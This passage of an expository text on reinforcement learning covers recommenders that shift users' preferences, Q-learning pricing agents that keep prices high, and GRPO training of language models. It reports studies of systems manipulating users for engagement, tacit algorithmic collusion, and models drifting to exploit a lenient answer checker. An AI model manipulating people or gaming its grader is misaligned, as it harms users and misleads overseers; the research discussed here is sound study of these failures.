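Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement and gathered users into one small region of the circle. What they ended up choosing was worth nothing by their original tastes. Training on the sum largely prevented this, but engagement was 30% lower. The high sum in the last column is unsurprising, since that recommender was trained to maximise it.

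In practice, a platform would have to use the learned network in place of the true users. Carroll and colleagues found that the network still ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one, which was trained without the extra scores. Its estimated sum was 7.17, and its true sum was 3.36. The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would benefit the recommender, so the results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

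### A model with more than one reward function

In the 2022 method, someone has to decide which preferences to score by and how to weight them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make that decision explicit with a dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states to the ordinary MDP. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about a person that affects how they judge the agent's actions, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's action affects which $\theta$ comes next:

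$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In one of their examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first gives −100 to being shown them and 10 to being left alone. Once he has seen them he becomes a believer, who gives 100 to being shown more and −100 to being left alone. Over two steps, the totals are:

| Preferences used for scoring | Show conspiracy theories twice | Leave Bob alone twice |
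|---|---|---|
| Bob's original ones | −200 | 20 |
| The believer's | 200 | −200 |
| Those Bob has at each step | 0 | 20 |

The original Bob and the believer rank the two policies in opposite orders. A recommender rewarded for engagement maximises the last row, since each click reflects the user's tastes at the time. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone still gives the higher total, but over three steps converting him does, by 100 to 30.

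Most people would side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers, in which Diana is tired and doesn't want her digital trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would side with the later Diana, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count.

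Adding $\theta$ to the state does not settle the question either. Once someone has chosen how to score a whole history, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, if necessary with the full history as its state. The axioms for a single reward are no help with that choice, because they start from one given set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make it:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Fault |
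|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards changing people when the later gain is large enough |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even with one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock in old preferences and leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
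| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, with no influence on how they change | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, counting only the next step | Weaker systems, which may still gain from influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All of them: each must rate the policy at least as good as doing nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

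The fault in the initial reward is easy to miss because an agent judged by a person's initial preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even after he comes to hate it.

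Several of these objectives also require specifying what would happen if the system did nothing. Doing nothing is hard to define for a recommender, because an app has to show something. One option is to use random slates, as in the 2022 experiments, but a random feed also influences people.

### Whether a short horizon is enough

One reply is that most recommenders don't plan far enough ahead for any of this to matter. A system that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to change someone's tastes to get more clicks next month. It would not show Bob the first conspiracy video, because doing so lowers its reward by 100. Shorter planning horizons also rule out any influence that takes many steps.

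The reply is right about Bob but does not hold in general. Clickbait gets more clicks immediately but later makes users trust the recommendations less, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons. A recommender can also change people without gaining from the change. In the 2022 simulations, the short-term recommender pushed users towards the same region as the reinforcement learning recommender did, though less strongly. And if Bob starts believing conspiracy theories for some other reason, a short-term system will keep showing them to him.

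Two field experiments published in 2026 found lasting effects of deployed recommenders, though neither compared short horizons with long ones. Luo and colleagues studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some sleep, but only for randomly selected users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

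Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos and learned from the campaign that they already wanted more. Those users' feeds continued to include more celebrity videos after the boost ended. But if the campaign had given them a new taste for these videos, they would also have watched more and then been shown more, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from behaviour alone.

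The other experiment measured attitudes directly. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Bocconi University, nearly 5,000 active users in the United States took part. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. Users who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with.

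These are political opinions, not tastes in content, and the experiment does not show that X's algorithm gained engagement by changing them. It does show that the environment did not reset when the algorithm was turned off. Switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. According to the University of St.Gallen, the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An earlier study of Facebook during the 2020 US election found that turning the algorithm off made no measurable difference to political attitudes, but that does not rule out that the feed had already influenced them.

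## Pricing algorithms that learn against each other

A shop that sets prices by reinforcement learning may compete with another shop that does the same. Each program is then part of the other's environment, and each keeps changing its policy to raise its own profit. The users of a recommender also change in response to what they see, but they do not run a learning algorithm. Unlike Go, competition between the shops is not zero-sum, because both can profit from high prices at their customers' expense.

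Competition law mostly targets firms that explicitly agree to keep prices high, so it would be hard to apply to programs that arrived at high prices without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs can do this.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the main experiment, two simulated sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both set a price at the same time, and a fixed formula determines how much each sells. If each seller maximized its current-period profit given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. Each seller's actions are 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives $15 \times 15 = 225$ states,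 and its reward is its profit.

The sellers use Q-learning, the method that DQN extends with a neural network. Each seller keeps a table with one value for every combination of state and price, 3,375 in all. When it charges price $p$ in state $s$, earns profit $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\big]$$

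The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.15 and the discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.95. In period $t$ the seller picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, where $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, and otherwise picks the price with the highest value. This probability is still 67% after 100,000 periods and falls to 2% after a million. A run ends when neither seller's preferred prices have changed for 100,000 periods, and nearly all runs reached that point.

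Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a seller's average profit at the end, $\pi^N$ the profit at competitive prices and $\pi^M$ the profit at monopoly prices. Across all the learning and exploration rates they tried, $\Delta$ was between 70% and 90%, and in the main experiment it was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

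Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded with a price of about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. They concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. As further evidence, the profit gain dropped to 16% when they lowered $\gamma$ to 0.35, which makes future punishment matter less. The gain was also small for sellers with no memory, which cannot punish a price cut.

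### One update by the rival

A seller in this experiment does not face an MDP. The next state includes the rival's next price, which depends on the rival's value table, and that table changes as the rival learns. A version with only two prices makes this easy to see. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate the profits when the low price is the competitive one and the high price is the monopoly one:

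| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.3375 |
| High | Low | 0.1180 |
| Low | High | 0.3679 |
| Low | Low | 0.2229 |

Suppose both sellers charged the high price last period, and that in this state B's table gives 4.60 to the low price and 4.59 to the high one. B would normally charge the low price, and A would earn 0.1180 from a high price. But this time B happens to explore and charges the high price. A does too, so both earn 0.3375 and the next state is the same as before. B updates its entry for the high price to

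$$0.85 \times 4.59 + 0.15\,(0.3375 + 0.95 \times 4.60) \approx 4.608$$

B now prefers the high price. If A charges the high price again and B does not explore, A earns 0.3375 instead of 0.1180, although the state and A's action are the same.

The state would be Markov again if it also included B's table and the time, which sets the exploration rate. In the full experiment, B's table contains 3,375 numbers, none of which A can see. A longer record of prices would help A guess them, but they depend on every price either seller has charged since the start.

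Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the best policy in a finite MDP, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. The proof also requires the environment's rules to stay fixed, and they do not when a rival seller is learning too. Nothing then guarantees that the two sellers will settle down, or that either will end with a best reply to the other. Calvano and colleagues could only test for this after the runs, and found that in about half of them both sellers were playing best replies along the path of prices they had settled on.

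### Punishment, or a return from anywhere

Economists usually count high prices as collusion only if the sellers also deter undercutting, so that keeping the price high is in each seller's interest. The programs' response to the forced price cut is the main evidence that they had learned to deter it.

The same response can come from strategies that fail to deter undercutting, as den Boer and colleagues show with the two-price market. Suppose A and B each charge the low price only after a period in which A undercut B. If someone forces A to undercut once, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses money overall if $\gamma$ is above about 0.27, so this looks like punishment. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could undercut in every period and earn 0.3679 each time instead of 0.3375.

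Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the 15-price experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and then switched learning off. Forcing a seller to cut its price had the same effect as in the original. But when they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs, and prices then recovered in the same way. Responding to a price increase like this would do little to deter undercutting. In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every one of the 225 states, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

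Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their runs and interpreted it as an ability to resume cooperation. They also pointed out that after a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again. This makes sense as punishment but would be odd in a system that was simply drifting back to its earlier prices.

The two teams also disagree on whether a seller could profit by cheating. Calvano and colleagues estimate that sellers lose an average of 0.2% of profit by replying imperfectly to their rivals. Once one seller stops learning, the other faces an ordinary MDP with 225 states, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved exactly. The best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and at least one seller could gain in all but one pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test considered only one price change at a time,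 which would miss plans that require several. Their runs stopped after two million periods, whether or not the sellers had settled. In five pairs trained until they settled, the average gain was 10.4%.

If each seller had learned a general punishment strategy, that strategy should also work with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different runs without letting them learn further. Average prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had earlier tried new pairings with learning left on. The sellers' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then largely recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

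The evidence for high prices in this simulated market is strong, but the evidence that punishment sustains them is much weaker than it first seemed. The tests with learning switched off cover only sellers that use value tables. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports a recognisable pattern of reward and punishment among sellers that use neural networks.

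### Prices the sellers stopped trying

High prices can also last because the sellers never learn that a lower price would earn more. For example, two sellers in the two-price market might have no memory and maximize only current-period profit. Both charge the high price and value it at 0.3375. Each last tried the low price when its rival was also charging it, so each values the low price at 0.2229. Q-learning updates only the value of the price just charged, so the low price's value stays at 0.2229 and neither seller undercuts.

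A seller that knows the demand formula can also work out what the other price would have earned. It would change its value for the low price to 0.3679 and start undercutting. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in simulations that prices were high when sellers updated only the value of the price they chose, but low when they updated the values of all prices. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain this result theoretically in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that competitive prices are the only lasting outcome for memoryless sellers that update the value of every price.

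Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that sellers with a memory can get stuck too. If sellers remember the last prices and start with every value at zero, they have some chance of charging the same high price throughout the exploration phase and then keeping it for good. The same proof works for the competitive price, so luck during exploration can decide which price the sellers end up with. The paper also identifies value tables that do make sellers punish price cuts, so high prices may have different explanations in different runs of the same algorithm.

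Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices spurious when they arise in markets where collusion is impossible or could not be an equilibrium. Their earlier reply to Asker and colleagues, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), argues that sellers that explore at random learn genuine collusion, even if they update only the value of the price they chose. The drop in profits at low $\gamma$ supports this view, since future punishment should have little effect on a seller that has simply failed to explore. But Calvano and colleagues had noted in 2020 that changing $\gamma$ also changes how fast the sellers learn, so the drop may partly reflect learning speed.

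The amount of exploration and the choice of algorithm also affect prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that explore enough do not collude, and it finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) tested several standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most pairs ended near competitive prices, but two copies of an algorithm called UCB stayed close to the highest price allowed.

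### Too slow to matter to a firm

Even if the sellers learn to punish, they may take too long for a firm to benefit. Learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods, but den Boer and colleagues calculate that at $\gamma = 0.95$, profit earned after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1% of a seller's discounted total. During those 165 periods, the sellers choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn about 0.28 per period, compared with 0.22 at competitive prices, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one.

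A discount rate $\gamma$ closer to 1 gives later profits more weight and is more realistic if a period lasts only minutes. In the two-price market, however, the share of runs that ended in punishment strategies fell to zero as $\gamma$ approached 1. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their programs in simulation first, but the new pairings show that most of what a seller learns is specific to its partner.

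The experiments also give both sellers the same algorithm, settings and starting time. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* suggests that firms would need an explicit agreement to synchronise this closely. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that choosing the settings jointly would itself be explicit collusion.

### Fuel stations and language models

The best-known field evidence comes from German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues linked its adoption to higher profit margins, as *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) notes. They found that margins rose only in markets with more than one station. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since better forecasts of demand should have helped a station without rivals too. But firms rarely disclose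 how their pricing software works, so this result doesn't establish whether the stations used reinforcement learning or punished price cuts.

Language models can set prices without a long training phase. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models act as competing sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Such sellers therefore avoid the slow learning that den Boer and colleagues criticise. The models' weights stay fixed during the game, but each seller writes notes to itself that its rivals cannot read. Each seller therefore still faces rivals with a hidden, changing state, but that state is text instead of a value table.

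### Repairs and what they assume

A Markov game treats the rival seller as another agent rather than a fixed part of the environment. The natural solution is an equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by changing its own policy alone. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the model assumes every agent sees the full state, and that methods based on equilibria either assume unlimited computing power or work only in small problems.

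A pricing game can also have several equilibria. With two prices and $\gamma = 0.95$, it is an equilibrium for both sellers always to charge the low price, which is worth $0.2229/0.05 = 4.46$ to each. It is also an equilibrium for both to charge the high price until one undercuts, and the low price from then on. This is worth 6.75 to each, and a seller that undercuts gets only $0.3679 + 0.95 \times 4.46 \approx 4.60$. The theory does not predict which of the two equilibria the sellers will learn. In a two-player zero-sum game, this would not affect their payoffs, because all equilibria have the same value.

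In centralised training, the value function receives the observations and actions of all the agents while they learn, and each agent later acts on its own observations. Once all the actions are known, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on anyone's changing policy. AlphaStar's value function used the opponent's observations for a similar purpose. The method requires one developer to have access to all the learners, which is reasonable for a team that shares a reward. Competing shops that trained their programs together would come close to making an agreement that competition law forbids.

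A seller can instead try to predict how its rival will learn. In the worked example, B's entry for the high price rose partly because A charged the high price too, and a seller that anticipated this could choose its prices to influence what its rival learns. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that such methods often assume the other agents are not doing the same. If both sellers do this, A has to predict B's prediction of A's prediction, and so on without end.

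Meulemans and colleagues change the boundary between agent and environment by including the agent's policy in the world it predicts. The agent considers many possible "universes", each describing the environment, the other agents and the agent itself, and updates their probabilities as it observes what happens. It predicts its own actions along with its observations. If the true universe is among those it considers, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the truth even though the other agents keep learning. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents meeting this condition approach a kind of equilibrium in which each acts as well as possible given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to itself.

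The condition is hard to meet because each agent's set of universes has to include ones containing agents as complex as itself. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a set that includes every computable universe and with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets such agents reason about one another. The resulting agents are an ideal that a shop's pricing program could only approximate.

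Such an agent also treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose the two-price game lasts one round, and a seller believes that its rival will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$. The high price has the higher expected profit when

$$0.3375\,q + 0.1180\,(1-q) > 0.2229\,q + 0.3679\,(1-q)$$

which holds for $q$ above about 0.69. Two sellers that run copies of the same program could therefore both charge the monopoly price in a single round, with no punishment and no agreement. Standard game theory rules this out, because whatever the rival does, the low price earns more.

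## A language model trained to answer questions

Nothing outside a language model changes while it writes an answer. The model produces the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receives a grade once the answer is complete. Developers apply this reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate example answers.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, review how researchers describe this task as an MDP. The usual choices are:

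| Part of the MDP | For a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all the tokens written so far |
| Action | The next token, from a vocabulary of about 32,000 to 150,000 |
| Transition | Append the token to the text |
| Reward | Zero until the end, then one number from a checking program or a learned preference model |
| Discount rate | 1 |
| Episode | One answer, up to an end marker or a length limit |

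If $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ the $t$-th token, the state is $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, and the next state is $(s_t, y_t)$ with probability 1. All the randomness comes from the policy, which is the model.

Each step is simple, but an answer takes many steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives typical answer lengths of about 500 tokens for a school maths problem and 10,000 to over 30,000 for a hard competition problem. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{2500}$ possible texts of 500 tokens.

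### How the seven assumptions hold

Most of the seven assumptions hold here without any engineering. The environment doesn't change while the model computes a token, however long that takes. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, and appending a token always works the same way. A program can repeat an episode by sending the prompt again, or restart from the middle by giving the model a partial answer to continue. A balloon flight over the Pacific can't be restarted partway like this. Zhang warns that restarting restores the text but not the exact internal state of the computation, which adds some noise.

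The observation is complete, but only because the state is the whole history, and long histories almost never recur.

The boundary between agent and environment is also clear, though the environment contains very little. The model cannot erase a token once it has written it, so by Sutton and Barto's convention the earlier tokens belong to the environment. Apart from the prompt, those tokens are just a record of the agent's own actions. The only other part of the environment is the grader, which takes most of the design work.

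### GRPO on four sampled answers

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 model. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers and a grader gives each a reward $r_i$. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This number, the advantage, is positive for answers that did better than the group's average. In simplified form, training then maximises

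$$\frac{1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \hat A_i \cdot \frac{\rho_{i,1} + \rho_{i,2} + \dots + \rho_{i,L_i}}{L_i}\Big]$$

where $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of its $t$-th token divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. The full version also limits how far $\rho$ can usefully move in one update, which is called clipping, and often adds a penalty for drifting from the original model.

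Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. With some example lengths, the credit is:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Length in tokens | Credit for each token |
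|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 100 | 0.0173 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 100 | −0.0058 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 200 | −0.0029 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 400 | −0.0014 |

Every token in the first answer receives 0.0173, whether it is part of the decisive equation or the word "the". If the second answer set up the problem correctly and made a mistake only in the last line, its correct steps receive the same penalty as the mistake. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

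### The argument that this is a bandit

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that the MDP in this description is unnecessary. They object to defining the state as only a list of the agent's past actions and to dividing the final reward equally among all tokens. Given both choices, they say, the problem is a contextual bandit in which the question is the context and the complete answer, built token by token, is the single action.

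The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An update that weights every term on the right equally is therefore an update to the probability of the whole answer. GRPO's division by length changes how much each answer counts, but the tokens within an answer still count equally. Apart from clipping, which applies to each token separately, the update is the same as if the whole answer were a single step.

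I find the second choice much more important to this argument than the first.

 

A maze also has predictable transitions, and one could describe any route through it as a single large action, but knowing which turn was wrong would still help. The task becomes a bandit in practice because GRPO does not use the value of partial answers. Other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), use that value on the same MDP. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it.

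Equal credit, which weights every token by the final reward, pushes the policy in the same direction, averaged over many samples, as weighting each token by its real contribution, leaving aside GRPO's divisions by length and standard deviation. However, the individual updates are noisier. *OPPO* (2026) explains that equal credit spreads the randomness of the final reward over every position, while accurate token-level credit concentrates the signal on the tokens that mattered.

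A bandit is still a reinforcement learning problem, because the model has to find good answers by trying them and receives a grade instead of the right answer. *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends treating the whole answer as one action, since the reward arrives only at the end, and trains the model with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise describes training on human preferences as bandit-like, with one reward for the whole response.

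### Filtered fine-tuning as a substitute

If the bandit argument is right, a simpler method should work about as well as GRPO. Samineni and colleagues tested one that they call filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The current model writes five answers to each question, and a checker labels them right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, with equal weights. They also tried training on only the right answers and on only the wrong ones.

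The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by two small Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.7 | 0.1 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
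| Filtered, right and wrong answers | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| Filtered, right answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Filtered, wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |

The methods scored about the same on GSM8K. Even a model trained only to avoid its wrong answers did nearly as well as the others, which suggests that it could already do much of the arithmetic before this training. Countdown is a better test, and there the larger model scored 5.5 points higher with GRPO than with the closest substitute. On GSM8K with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO, PPO and the two-sided filtered method were all within two points of one another.

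The two methods therefore perform similarly, but the substitute is "supervised" only in a loose sense. It learns from the current model's own attempts, lowers the probability of failures, and keeps GRPO's clipping, so it could equally be called a reinforcement learning algorithm with fixed weights.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested a more conventional kind of fine-tuning. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote 192 answers to each question in a single round, and training used only the correct ones. Each question required applying a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and reporting a result such as a sum or median. On the main set of questions, GRPO scored 77.8%, while fine-tuning scored 66.9%, slightly below the starting model's 67.3%. GRPO also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets, although Chaudhry had tuned the settings only for fine-tuning.

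Sampling new answers from the updated model in three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. GRPO sampled new answers at each of its 300 steps and also learned from failures, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the remaining 7.7 points. The experiment used only one synthetic task, with three runs per method, but it shows that filtering alone is a poor substitute for GRPO.

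GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. Accuracy on a single random attempt rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model already solved 98% of a sample of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues found a further difference when they changed the rules after training. Their models had to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. Face cards counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. But the models could revise their answers after feedback from a checker, so the problem had more than one step. The comparison also did not include fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers.

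### Why the answers get longer

Models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning progresses, and DeepSeek presented this as a sign that R1 was learning to reason. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to how GRPO distributes credit. In the example with four answers, each token of the 400-token wrong answer receives a quarter of the penalty given to each token of the 100-token one. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more than long ones. Among correct answers, it favors short ones, whose tokens each receive more credit.

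Their measurements on Countdown fit this. Wrong answers grew much longer during GRPO training, while correct ones grew only slightly. When the model trained on correct answers alone, neither kind grew much.

However, this explanation combines two separate choices: giving equal credit to every token in an answer and dividing by the answer's length, $L_i$. Only the division favours length by itself, and a variant called Dr. GRPO removes it. Chaudhry also used a version that gives every token in a batch the same weight, so the penalty per token was no smaller for long wrong answers, but the answers still grew. On two of the three question sets, about 8% of the GRPO models' test answers reached the limit of 4,352 tokens, compared with 2% to 3% after fine-tuning. Division by length can therefore explain some of the growth but probably not all of it, and some problems may need longer working.

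### Giving credit to single steps

To restore sequential credit, a designer needs the value of each partial answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value $V(s_t)$ is the probability that the model will finish correctly from there. The ideal credit for a token is the change it makes to this probability:

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \sum_t A_t = R - V(s_1)$$

Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem. A good set-up raises the chance to 50% and the right equation raises it to 90%, but then an arithmetic slip reduces it to zero. If each step's credit is the change in that chance, the credits are 0.25, 0.40 and −0.90, which add up to −0.25. GRPO would instead penalise all three steps.

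A program can estimate these values by restarting the model from a partial answer several times and counting the successes. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested whether the benefit justifies the extra computation. They cut each answer at five points and sampled four continuations from each. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with plain GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of the generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With the same training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead.

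Using one continuation per cut reduced the gap to 2.2 points at equal training time. Choosing questions that the model had roughly a 50% chance of solving helped more, raising its accuracy by 0.8 points and another model's by 1.7. Groups of answers to such questions usually contain both right and wrong ones.

These answers had at most 380 tokens, and results may differ for longer ones. Yang and colleagues describe two versions of PPO, VC-PPO and VAPO, that benefit from a learned critic when the reasoning is long. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tests GRPO on classic control tasks and reports that critics remain essential for the long tasks.

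Step-level credit sometimes needs no extra sampling. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to grade each command in a proof. Every token still receives credit based on the result of the whole proof, and the first token of each command receives additional credit for that command. This works only where a program can check the individual steps.

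### What changes to the standard MDP have gained

Yang and colleagues call the standard description "a reasonable default, not a constraint". It requires little task-specific engineering and has produced strong results, but researchers have improved on each part of it in particular settings.

- **State.** Replacing old text with a summary, or erasing intermediate working, leaves more room for further reasoning.
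- **Actions.** Blocking tokens that would break a required grammar guarantees well-formed output. Some researchers replace tokens with a smaller set of learned actions, but they have tested this only on models of moderate size.
- **Ending.** The model decides when its own episode ends, much as AlphaStar chose the length of its turns. A method called ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers over a length limit and tightens the limit during training, which teaches the model to reason more briefly.
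- **Discount rate.** Nearly everyone uses $\gamma = 1$. A lower value would favour short answers without a separate penalty. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer of 500 tokens would be worth 0.61 at its first token, and one of 5,000 tokens only 0.007. Few researchers have tried this.

The largest gains come from a change to the state. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained models on logic puzzles in two ways. One model received the starting position and the list of its moves so far, so it had to work out the current position itself. The other received the current position after every move. With the same learning algorithm and the same base model, Qwen3-4B, the success rates were:

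| Puzzle | List of moves | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

Both the position and the history have the Markov property, but positions recur, unlike most histories. The method suits puzzles because the position is easy to define and update. Yuan and Xie suggest that in mathematics the state could be the set of results proved so far, but they tested the method only on puzzles.

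### Checkers and preference models

A reward from a checker fits the assumption of a fixed, outside reward well. The checker applies the same rule throughout training, either comparing the final answer with a known one or running the model's code against tests. The sequential part of the description fits less well, because the model takes thousands of actions before it receives its only reward. The checker also grades only the result, so a model can receive full reward for a right answer reached through faulty reasoning.

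Even a simple checker can reward something slightly different from what its designers wanted. Singh and colleagues asked models to put their answers in a box, but their default checker accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. The models gradually stopped using boxes. A stricter checker prevented this without reducing accuracy.

Checkers are no help with a request for a poem or advice, where no known answer exists. Developers instead collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second network to predict them. The usual formula gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ at

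$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

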